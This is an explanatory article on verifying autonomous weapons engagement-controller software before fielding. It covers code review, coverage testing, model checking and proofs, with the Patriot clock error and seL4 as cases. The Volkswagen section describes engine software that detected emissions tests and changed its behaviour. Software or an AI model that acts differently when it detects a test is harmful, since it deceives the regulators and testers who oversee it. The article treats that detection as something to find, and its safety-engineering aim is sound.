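# Verifying autonomous weapons software by code review and simulation before any field use

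## The engagement controller and the meaning of verification

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving that particular attack. Its engagement controller is the software that turns sensor data, rules and human authorisations into one of three outputs: fire, hold or abort. Verifying the controller means checking that it meets its specification, the written statement of what it must and must not do.

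Long before an autonomous weapon is first used in operations, engineers can read its code, prove properties of it mathematically and run it in simulation. Physical trials add to that evidence, and armed forces weigh all of it when they decide whether to field the weapon. The software matters more than it would with a gunner at the controls, who might catch a mistake before it does harm. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), removing human control shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

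### The kill chain

Military planners use the term kill chain for the sequence from detecting an object to assessing the result of an attack on it. The labels vary (US forces often teach find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), but the work runs roughly like this:

1. Detection. A sensor such as a radar or camera registers an object against the background.
2. Identification. A person or a program assigns the object to a class, such as hostile, friendly or unknown. The program is often a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training data and not from hand-written rules, and it attaches a confidence score to its answer.
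3. Tracking. Software joins successive measurements into a track, a running record of where the object is, how it is moving and when a sensor last measured it.
4. Decision. The engagement controller compares the track with the rules and authorisations in force, and outputs fire, hold or abort.
5. Engagement. On a fire output, the weapon acts.
6. Assessment. Sensors or people judge what happened and whether the engagement is over.

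Identification and tracking overlap in practice, since each new measurement can change the classification.

The controller receives tracks from the earlier stages. It also receives rules that commanders set in advance, such as which classes of object the weapon may engage and in what area, and an authorisation from an operator or commander, usually for a limited time. Its outputs include hold, which means no fire for now, and abort, which ends an engagement already under way if the weapon still allows that.

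The controller's inputs are records about the world, and a false record has the same format as a true one. If a classifier labels an airliner hostile with 97% confidence, even a flawless controller receives "hostile, 0.97" and treats the airliner like any other hostile track. Verifying the controller therefore covers only one link of the kill chain. Some analysts want regulators to examine the whole chain. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the kill chain itself as a weapon system, which would require a new legal definition.

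### Four definitions from the US directive

The main US policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its glossary defines four terms that any claim about untried weapons software depends on.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A weapon is still autonomous if an operator can stop it but need not approve each shot, and the department labels this kind operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not, so a weapon sent to attack whatever tanks of that model it finds is autonomous.

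The Department of Defense defines failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, and the causes it lists include coding errors, operator mistakes, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Someone reading the code is well placed to find the coding errors but much less well placed to find the rest. The glossary entry also says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. Without the condition about objectives, a controller that always output "hold" would count as perfect.

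The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as a weapon's attack on people or things that its commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This definition depends on human intentions, which the code does not contain, so engineers can check software only against the intentions that somebody has written down.

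Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use or placing it into such use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". A weapon can therefore fire live rounds many times without being fielded. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, ran a photograph of an Army robotic combat vehicle surrogate in a live-fire exercise in 2021, which does not count as fielding under this definition. In the same article, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, said the directive does not cover science and technology work, a phase that includes "field experiments". A field experiment is therefore not field use. A developer's statement that a controller has had no field operations leaves open whether it has been through years of range trials or has only run on a laptop.

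The directive's wording may change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, so anyone citing the 2023 text should check for a newer version. Opinions differ on how much needs fixing. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) called for an update, not an overhaul, but noted that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

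### A controller with five conditions

Consider an invented controller for point defence, the job of protecting a single ship or base from incoming missiles or drones. An operator switches it on and grants an authorisation for a limited period. From then on it may output fire without asking again, which makes it autonomous under the directive. But it may do so only if five conditions hold at that moment:

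- Identity: the track carries the class "hostile", with confidence at or above a set threshold.
- Zone: the track's position lies inside the authorised zone.
- Authorisation: the operator's authorisation has not expired.
- Separation: no friendly track lies within a set distance of the target's track.
- Freshness: the track data are no older than a set limit.

Using initials for the conditions, the rule is

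fire ⇒ I ∧ Z ∧ A ∧ S ∧ F

where ⇒ means "only if" and ∧ means "and". The arrow runs one way. Five true conditions permit fire but do not require it, and how the weapon would aim or choose among several targets does not come into it. What the rule pins down is when the controller must withhold fire. Each condition is either true or false, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and in 31 of them the output has to be hold or abort.

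The rule is an invariant, a property that must hold in every state the software can reach. These states include the half-second after a restart and the moment when the authorisation runs out while the controller is partway through its calculation. A tester who tries all 32 combinations once has covered the logic of the rule but hardly any of the states the software can reach.

Two of the conditions, Zone and Authorisation, closely follow a requirement in the Department of Defense directive and put it in a form a programmer can use. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or seek further input from the operator.

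### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

The glossary of the Department of Defense guidebook distinguishes verification from validation, which people often confuse. Verification assesses how well a system meets a specification requirement. Validation assesses, in "the most realistic environment achievable", whether the system meets the sponsor's operational need, so a system can pass either assessment and fail the other.

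Suppose the Freshness condition reads: "Treat a track as fresh if its latest update arrived within the past two seconds." The programmers implement exactly that, and reviewers find no fault in the code. A proof confirms that the controller never fires on a track whose last update arrived more than two seconds ago, and a large batch of simulated engagements produces no violation. Then, in the field, a congested data link delays an update by six seconds. A tenth of a second after the update arrives, the controller checks the arrival time and the track passes as fresh. An object moving at 200 metres per second has by then travelled about 1.2 kilometres from the recorded position. It may have left the authorised zone or be right beside a friendly aircraft. The Zone and Separation checks use the same outdated position, so they pass as well.

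The code correctly implemented a faulty specification, which counted time from the update's arrival instead of from the sensor's measurement. More tests against that specification would also have passed. To catch the mistake, someone has to ask what freshness is for or run the system on a link with realistic delays.

Such slips are unsurprising, since the Department of Defense guidebook lists incomplete, inconsistent, untestable or poorly defined requirements among the main difficulties in testing autonomous systems. Some official requirements are also hard to write as conditions. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term". That flexibility helps the policy cover many kinds of weapon, but it leaves code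 reviewers without a specific condition to check.

Congress has started to set more specific requirements. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would require systems to allow human supervision, include a method for intervention or termination, and keep records of target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Engineers can verify that a termination command works, but whether having one amounts to appropriate human judgment is still a question of validation, and in part a moral one.

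### From code review to combat

Evidence about a controller comes in seven main kinds. The table puts them in order of how much of the real situation is present.

| Evidence | What is real | What is simulated, staged or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | The source code, as text | Everything else; nothing runs |
| Mathematical proof | The code, or a model of it | The world, present only as written assumptions |
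| Software-in-the-loop simulation (SITL) | The controller code, running on ordinary computers | The weapon's processor, its sensors and the world |
| Hardware-in-the-loop simulation (HITL) | The code on the weapon's own processor, sometimes with its sensors | The rest of the weapon and the world |
| Range trials | The weapon, the weather and the physics | The target and the threat, both staged |
| Operational testing | The complete system, typical users and realistic conditions | The enemy, played by an opposing force |
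| Combat use | Everything | Nothing |

Everything above the bottom row can happen before fielding. The range trials are the first stage to produce live data, meaning measurements from physical tests, exercises or combat. SITL and HITL produce simulation output, even when some of the hardware is real. Many test engineers use HITL to mean "hardware in the loop", but the Department of Defense guidebook uses it to mean "human in the loop", so "passed HITL testing" on its own could mean either.

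Methods lower in the table are more realistic but tend to cover fewer cases, so the table does not rank evidence from weak to strong. A proof can cover every input its assumptions allow, and a simulation campaign can run through millions of engagements. A range trial might manage a few dozen firings, spread thinly over the operating envelope (the conditions in which the weapon is meant to work). For the five-condition controller, a proof could establish that no sequence of inputs ever leads it to fire on an expired authorisation, which no number of range firings could do. But an afternoon on the range with a busy data link might expose the six-second delay that the proof's assumptions left out.

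Developers therefore have to combine the kinds of evidence, usually in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence and assumptions behind it. Simulation results need further support because the simulator is itself software that could be wrong. Somebody has to validate it for its purpose, and an authority then accredits it, which means formally accepting it for one stated use. If a simulator is accredited only for studying radar coverage, developers can't use its results as evidence about when a controller withholds fire.

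### Zero incidents in zero engagements

The absence of field incidents should not count in favour of a weapon that has never been fielded. Let p be the chance that any one engagement is unintended, and suppose for simplicity that p is constant and engagements are independent. The chance of a clean record after n engagements is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After 20 engagements, a weapon with p = 1/2 has about a one-in-a-million chance of a clean record, while one with p = 1/1000 has a 98% chance, so 20 clean engagements would distinguish the two very well. With n = 0, the chance of a clean record is 1 for every value of p, so that record should not change anyone's estimate of p.

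Unlike a clean record from zero trials, a clean record in testing is evidence of how the software behaves, but only under the conditions tested.

The Senate committee's draft would also set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Near misses are useful because they ought to be more common than disasters, so records of them build up faster. But a system has to operate before it can produce any, and a count of incidents means little without a count of the occasions on which one could have occurred. The target selection records that the same draft requires could supply the count of occasions. Hours of service would be a poor substitute, because a point-defence system switched on for six months at a base where nothing approaches logs more than four thousand hours while its n in the formula remains zero.

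## What reading the code can establish

Code review is a natural place to start with a weapon that has never been used in an engagement, because it doesn't require any. Reviewers read the source code and look for any path through it that violates the specification. For the five-condition controller, that mostly means looking for a path to "fire" that skips one of the conditions.

### Reviewing the example controller

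Reviewers begin by tracing each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line back to the requirement it serves. This exposes missing features, as well as code that serves no requirement and may be left over from an older version. Reviewers do much of this by hand. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) judged in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that nobody could yet turn written standards into specifications that a tool can check. They added that most standards contain little about autonomy or uncertainty.

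Next, the reviewers list every path that leads to "fire". Here is a fragment of the controller, without the part that issues aborts:

```
 1  function decide(track, now):
 2      age   = now - track.measured_at
 3      fresh = age >= 0 and age <= MAX_AGE
 4      clear = hostile(track) and in_zone(track)
 5              and now < authorisation_expiry
 6              and no_friendly_near(track)
 7
 8      if shots_fired == 0:
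 9          if clear and fresh: return FIRE
10      else if target_survived:
11          if clear: return FIRE
12      return HOLD
```

A text search for FIRE turns up lines 9 and 11. For each line, the reviewer lists every condition that must be true for the program to reach it. Line 9 needs all five conditions. Line 11, which handles a second shot at a target that survived the first, needs Identity, Zone, Authorisation and Separation but not Freshness.

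The first explosion could blind the radar for several seconds, and the controller would then fire its second shot using an old position. The programmer may have missed this by assuming that the radar always has a good track on a target already under fire. Adding "and fresh" to line 11 fixes the fault. Moving the freshness test into "clear" is better, because code paths added later will then include it too.

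No line in the fragment looks wrong. Someone reading from top to bottom sees the program calculate and test freshness, and can easily assume freshness is handled properly. Working backwards from the dangerous output makes the omission much easier to spot.

The guards themselves come next, along with the data they rely on:

- Defaults: what does no_friendly_near return when the list of friendly tracks is empty? The list may be empty because no friendly aircraft are about or because the data link has failed, and a careless function returns "true" in both cases.
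- Stale data: line 3 checks the age of the target's track only. If a friendly aircraft's position is a minute old, the Separation check compares the target with a place the aircraft has left.
- Units: MAX_AGE might be in seconds and measured_at in milliseconds. In the control software of a science satellite, Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, describe a threshold that should have been 0.0017453 radians per second but stood in the code as 1.7453.
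- Number formats: a failed calculation can produce a special value called "not a number", and any greater-than or less-than comparison with it comes out false. "Fire only if confidence is at least 0.95" then withholds fire, while "hold if confidence is below 0.95" lets the track through.
- Timing: the program reads the clock once, before the checks. If they take 300 milliseconds, the authorisation can expire before the output reaches the launcher.
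- Error handling: if in_zone crashes on a corrupt map file, the controller might output hold, or its previous output might simply stay in force.

Most of these questions have counterparts in NASA's *SWE-134*, a requirement for safety-critical software. It requires integrity checks on inputs, prerequisite checks before hazardous commands, and a way to put the system into a safe state. It also forbids designs in which a single software event can start a hazard. The fragment would violate that rule even with line 11 repaired, unless a separate component must also authorize firing.

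### How many faults reviewers find

The measured detection rate of code review depends heavily on which errors the experimenter counts. Michael Fagan, who developed formal code inspection at IBM, reported in 1976 that inspections had caught 82% of the errors in one business program. His total included only errors that somebody eventually found, so the true share may have been lower.

In 1978 Glenford Myers gave 59 experienced professionals a program of about 60 statements with 15 known errors, and on average they found about a third of the errors. Groups that read the code did about as well as people who ran tests. Pairs who worked separately and then pooled their findings got the best results for the cost. In 1987 Victor Basili and Richard Selby compared code reading with two styles of testing. The 32 professional programmers in their study found the most faults by reading, but reading had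 no such clear advantage among the student groups.

These programs were small, so the percentages should not be applied to a weapon, but they do show why a clean review is limited evidence. If a reviewer catches a given fault one time in three, a clean report is still two-thirds as likely with the fault present as without it. A second, equally good reviewer would bring that down to four-ninths if their misses are independent. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same hard faults, so the gain is smaller.

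Developers can measure an AI code reviewer in the same way, by planting known faults in copies of the controller and counting both catches and false alarms. The planted faults should include missing checks as well as wrong ones, since a reviewer that spots every bad comparison might still approve line 11. An AI reviewer can reread the whole program after every change. But if the same model wrote the code, it may repeat any misreading of the specification in its review.

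The Department of War (DoW), as the administration prefers to call the Department of Defense, now has rules for AI-written code. Its chief information officer signed them on 31 August 2026, and they took effect on 8 September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). The instruction (DoW, 2026) classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, which would surely include a guard on "fire".

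Reviewers must look explicitly for safety implications, logical errors and "subtle bugs", among other things. They must review AI-written tests the same way. This is sensible because a model that misunderstood Freshness could write both a faulty guard and a test that the guard passes. Developers must also record which models and versions they used to generate or test the software. These requirements don't establish how many faults the human approver will catch, and Myers's results are a reason not to assume that the approver will catch nearly all of them.

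### Static analysis and coverage

Static analysis tools automatically check code without running it. They map the paths through a program, follow values along them and flag problems such as a variable read before it is set or a number too large for its storage. An off-the-shelf tool would probably pass line 11, because firing on an old track breaks no rule of the programming language. Somebody has to add the rule that every path to FIRE must include a freshness test, which the tool can then apply after every change to the code. No tool can settle every such question for every possible program, so tool designers have to accept some false alarms, misses or unanswered questions.

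Structural coverage measures how much of the code a set of tests runs. Measuring it usually requires running the code, but the result shows reviewers which parts the tests did not run. The weakest form, statement coverage, requires only that every line has run at least once. For the fragment, three runs could be enough, one each for a first shot, a second shot and a hold.

Aviation authorities expect modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical aviation software. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains its main requirement, which is that testers show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. For n conditions joined by "and", this takes n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Some aviation software contains expressions with more than 36 conditions. At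 100 tests a second, trying all the combinations of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years. NASA's *SWE-219* requires 100% MC/DC for safety-critical components.

The five-condition rule needs six tests instead of 32. The table labels each condition by its initial and uses T for true and F for false. The last two columns show the faulty fragment's output on each path.

| Test | I | Z | A | S | F | Rule | First shot | Second shot |
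|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | T | T | May fire | Fire | Fire |
| 2 | F | T | T | T | T | Withhold | Hold | Hold |
| 3 | T | F | T | T | T | Withhold | Hold | Hold |
| 4 | T | T | F | T | T | Withhold | Hold | Hold |
| 5 | T | T | T | F | T | Withhold | Hold | Hold |
| 6 | T | T | T | T | F | Withhold | Hold | Fire |

Test 6 exposes the fault only if testers run it on the second-shot path, and the coverage figure won't show that they need to. Because line 11 contains no freshness condition, testers could reach 100% MC/DC on the whole fragment without once presenting an old track for a second shot. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that tests written from the code cannot reveal a requirement that the code leaves out. Aviation practice is therefore to write the tests from the requirements and then use coverage to look for gaps. NASA's *SWE-189* lists a missing requirement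 among the possible reasons for uncovered code, so a gap can also point to a fault in the specification.

Some in the aviation industry complained that MC/DC was expensive and found little. Dupuy and Leveson checked this on about 6,000 lines of code that controlled the HETE-2 satellite's orientation. They tested the software against its specification, measured what those tests had missed, and wrote more tests to fill the gaps. The original tests had never exercised the checks for sensor data too old to act on, partly because the specification didn't mention those checks.

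The coverage work also revealed a mistake in the code that handled the satellite's solar paddles. Programmers had changed the record of the paddles' state from one bit to four, one for each paddle, but parts of the code still tested for the old value of 1. So when all four paddles were out, the software used the figures for a satellite with its paddles folded. The two sets of figures were so similar that nobody had noticed the difference in simulation. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of total testing time. This is a single case, but the faults were real and were found in flight software.

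### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air defence battery on duty there never engaged it, a different failure from the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure at Dhahran to the way the software converted time.

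The Patriot's computer counted the time since start-up in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To predict where a target would appear next, the software had to convert that count into seconds, which amounts to multiplying by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100… and never ends, much as 1/3 never ends in decimal. The computer's registers held 24 bits, so it dropped the rest. GAO put the clock error after 100 hours at 0.3433 seconds. Since 100 hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second, the loss per tenth was

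0.3433 ÷ 3,600,000 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds,

which is what remains if 0.1 stops after 23 binary places.

The radar searched for the target inside a window called the range gate, and the clock error shifted that window by the target's speed times the error. After 100 hours the error was 0.3433 seconds, so for a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres per second, the window shifted by about 687 metres.

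| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the target lay outside the window, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO's distances imply a Scud speed of 2,000 metres per second, but elsewhere GAO gives it as 3,750 miles per hour. At that lower speed, the final shift would be about 575 metres, still four times the shift needed to lose the target.

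A uniformly slow clock shouldn't do this much damage, because the software subtracts one time from another and most of the error should cancel. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate conversion into only some parts of the program, so the Patriot was subtracting a slightly wrong time from a nearly right one. Line 11 of the example has the same kind of fault, because one path has a protection that another lacks.

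Short tests would have shown almost no error, because after an hour the window was off by only 7 metres, about a twentieth of the shift that would cause a failure. The designers had expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place.

Reading the code could have revealed the whole problem. GAO staff later confirmed the cause by working through the assembly code and machine instructions. Before the war, a reviewer would have needed to notice that the error grew with running time and then ask how long a battery might run. The designers would have said a few hours, and the fault would have seemed harmless.

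Field data came closest to preventing the deaths. Israeli forces had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February the US Patriot office received their finding that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system lost its target when the shift reached 50%. Because the shift grew in proportion to time, that would happen after about 20 hours, but the Army officials did not do that calculation. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected version reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. Until then, switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

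### Volkswagen's test-detecting engine software

Code review has to allow for software that deliberately behaves differently under test, as well as for accidental faults like the Patriot's clock drift. Regulators measured the emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published speed profile. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, shows how the engine software recognised this test. At start-up, if temperatures and air pressure were in a normal range, the software selected a low-emission mode. It then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed, using up to seven pairs of curves that marked out known test cycles. Once the car's driving fell outside every pair, the software switched to its ordinary road mode, in which some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

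The laboratory tests ran this code, but they kept the car inside the curves, so they measured only the clean mode. Contag and colleagues wrote a static analysis tool that needed no car or laboratory. It searched the engine software for pairs of curve look-ups that use the same elapsed time and together set an upper and a lower limit on distance. They found 406 potential cheating devices among 926 software images.

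The researchers knew what to look for, since US regulators had publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015. Their tool also worked only on curves. A cruder device in the Fiat 500X, which cut back the cleaning cycle of its nitrogen oxide trap 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, was found by manual analysis. For a weapon, it is useful to search for anything that differs between a test and real use, such as a simulation flag or the coordinates of a test range, and check whether it can affect a code path that leads to "fire". Leftover test code on such a path could do as much harm as deliberate cheating.

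### Binaries, settings and learned components

The weapon runs a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code, and the binary can differ from the source in ways that matter. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement may cover 75% or less of the machine-level statements. The developers of the HETE-2 satellite tested its modules on workstations, but the satellite's own processor needed a different compiler, so those tests could not catch that compiler's mistakes. Contag and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing binaries directly, though binaries are much harder to read. DoW requires an automated build process that generates a verifiable history of the software's origin. That history can link the binary in the weapon to the reviewed source, but it can't show that the compiler translated the source correctly.

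Settings can change behaviour without any change to the code. Bosch wrote the engine software, and according to a UC San Diego news release, the carmakers enabled the cheating code by entering specific parameters. Contag and colleagues list the test detection as deactivated in six software images for the Amarok pickup from April 2013, and found it matching test cycles in images from the following month. In the example controller, the check "age <= MAX_AGE" is sound if MAX_AGE is two seconds but worthless if it is two hours. Reviewers therefore need to approve the configuration file along with the code, and to check that the program rejects absurd values.

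The possible interactions between parts of the software quickly become too numerous to check by reading. Two tasks of ten steps each, running side by side, can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and three such tasks in more than five trillion. The steps might include an authorisation expiring, a track updating or a restart beginning, and no team will read through every order. Reviewers can reduce the number of orders by insisting on simple designs, and a mathematical proof of the invariant can cover every order that its assumptions allow. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, ties the amount of checking to how much control the software has and how much harm it could do.

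A learned component has no written decision rules for reviewers to read. They can read the code around an image classifier to confirm that it loads the approved version, supplies images in the right format and applies the confidence threshold correctly. But whether the classifier labels an airliner "hostile" depends on what may be millions of numerical weights, and reading them would not tell a reviewer which aircraft it will get wrong.

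## What mathematical proof adds

A computer can quickly check all 184,756 ways to interleave the steps of two ten-step tasks. Engineers call this kind of work formal verification, and Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2021) name two typical kinds of tool for it in *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements*. A model checker examines every state a system can reach, and a theorem prover uses logical proof to show that the system behaves correctly.

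### A six-state model of the controller

Written for a model checker, the example controller's invariant gains one symbol:

□(fire ⇒ I ∧ Z ∧ A ∧ S ∧ F)

The box is a temporal logic operator that means "at every moment of every possible run". Timing matters because the code tests the conditions slightly before it outputs the command to fire.

A model in which Identity, Zone, Separation and Freshness always hold shows what can go wrong in between. Because those four conditions are fixed, the model has to record only the controller's progress and whether the authorisation is still valid.

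| State | Controller | Authorisation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About to check | Valid | 2 (check passes) or 4 (authorisation expires) |
| 2 | Check passed | Valid | 3 (controller fires) or 5 (authorisation expires) |
| 3 | Firing | Valid | 1 (next cycle) |
| 4 | About to check | Expired | 4 (check fails, controller holds) |
| 5 | Check passed | Expired | 6 (controller fires) |
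| 6 | Firing | Expired | Invariant broken |

The checker starts at state 1 and follows every possible move. The first move takes it to states 2 and 4, and the second to states 3 and 5. The third takes it to state 6, where the controller fires without authorisation. The checker then prints the path 1 → 2 → 5 → 6, in which the check passes, the authorisation expires and the controller fires.

Testers could easily miss an authorisation that expires between the check and the output. If that gap is 300 milliseconds and an authorisation lasts ten minutes, a test that fires at a random moment in those ten minutes has a 1-in-2,000 chance of exposing the error. The model checker finds it every time because it tries the expiry at every step.

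A second check just before the output would shorten the gap but not close it. A better fix is to let the check pass only if the authorisation has more than D seconds left, where D is the longest possible delay between reading the clock and firing. States 5 and 6 then become unreachable.

Real controllers have far more states than this model. One 32-bit timer has about 4.3 billion values, and two have about 18 quintillion combinations. Engineers therefore simplify, as in this model, where "valid" and "expired" replace a clock. But a simplification can remove the fault they are looking for. If checking and firing had been modeled as a single step, states 2 and 5 would not exist and the checker would have found nothing wrong.

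Some tools check program code directly instead of relying on hand-built models. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) covers the 15th competition among such tools, which included a demonstration category for C programs whose parts run side by side. Autonomous systems are also an established subject for model checking. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a 2019 survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, lists work on certifying pilotless aircraft this way.

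### Proving the repair

Theorem proving doesn't need to list states. Let r be the time left on the authorisation and d the time since the controller read the clock. The repaired check passes only if r > D when d = 0. From then on, r falls exactly as fast as d rises, so r + d stays the same and remains greater than D. If the controller fires while d ≤ D, then

r > D − d ≥ 0,

and the authorisation is still valid. This short argument covers every possible length of authorisation and every moment of expiry, which no set of tests could do. In practice, engineers write such arguments in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step.

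The proof assumes that the controller always fires within D seconds of reading the clock, or not at all. That depends on the weapon's processor and whatever else is running on it, so someone has to establish D separately. The proof also assumes that the authorisation ends only by running out. If the operator can withdraw it early, r drops to zero at once and the proof no longer applies. A reviewer can find this gap in the specification by asking whether the operator can cancel, even though every step of the proof is correct.

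### seL4, CompCert and HACMS

The best-known proof about real software concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls access to memory and the processor. In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code follows its specification. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, gives the figures:

- 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500
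- 600 lines of assembly code, which the proof left out along with the start-up code
- 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 for each line of C covered
- about 25 person-years of work, including design, new research and new tools

The proof of the seL4 operating system kernel covered between one and two lines of C per person per day, assuming 220 working days a year. David Parnas objected in 1985 that program proofs covered only small programs, and seL4 is still small compared with most weapons software.

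The team later filled some of the gaps. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe proofs that seL4 enforces access rights and that its binary correctly implements the C code. Because of the binary proof, users no longer have to trust the compiler, as a post on the developer blog microkerneldude explains.

CompCert addresses the compiler problem for C programs in general. It is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it generates behaves as the source code requires. Xavier Leroy, who led the work, reported in 2009 that it took about 42,000 lines of proof-assistant code and three person-years. In 2011, researchers tested a range of compilers with randomly generated programs. The seL4 project's page on its proofs quotes their finding that, after about six CPU-years of testing, CompCert's development version was the only compiler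 in which they could find no wrong-code errors. They had found errors in earlier versions, in parts that the proof did not cover.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, brought this kind of software to military aircraft through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. The teams worked first on a small quadcopter and later on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. On the helicopter's mission computer, seL4 kept the software in separate compartments. Professional attackers who started with full control of the camera's compartment could crash the software inside it but could not break out or disturb the flight.

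HACMS is good evidence that proved components can work in a real aircraft, but its proofs covered separation and security, not whether the helicopter would make good decisions. An engagement controller running on seL4 would have some protection against a video program that overwrites its memory, but it would still fire on an old track if its programmers had left out the freshness test.

### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

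Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. The systems keep copies of data consistent across several computers and range from 20,000 to 54,000 lines, including proofs. The team read the code, tested it with faulty networks and file systems, and found 16 bugs.

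| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not rule out carrying out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries led IronFleet's framework to accept incorrect programs |
| Shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that a whole request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
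| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The absence of protocol bugs in the systems with proofs is impressive, because such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs among the known bugs in mature systems without proofs. But the 16 bugs found elsewhere in the systems with proofs caused failures such as server crashes and wrong answers, and most came from false assumptions about the world outside the proof.

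One bug in Chapar would be especially worrying in a weapon. When the network delivered the same message twice, Chapar applied the second copy as if it were new, which could overwrite a more recent value. A weapon with that bug could restore an authorisation that the operator had just withdrawn.

The three systems were research prototypes, so the count can't predict how many bugs a weapon would have. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, also argued that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques for the same money. The objection is reasonable, since 25 person-years would also allow a great deal of testing. But the study suggests using both proof and testing. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools aimed at the edges of the proofs, and these tools could detect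 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Proofs about neural networks

Neural networks are mathematical functions, so verification tools can prove properties of them. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

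In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is almost straight ahead and approaching. It applies to distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, bearings within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, nearly opposite headings and speeds above roughly 960 feet per second. These ranges contain infinitely many combinations of inputs, so testing can only sample them.

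Most leading tools calculate bounds on a network's output. Suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum, and the tool must prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so a simple bound on the sum is 2, which is too loose. The tool therefore splits the input range at zero. In each half, one neuron is always 0 and the other is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1, which proves the property. Larger networks may need enormous numbers of splits.

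Checking an ACAS Xu property once took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verification tools, each case had a limit of about two minutes. Three tools settled all 186 cases, proving the property in 139 and finding an input that broke it in the other 47 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). MathWorks now includes the task in its commercial software as a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

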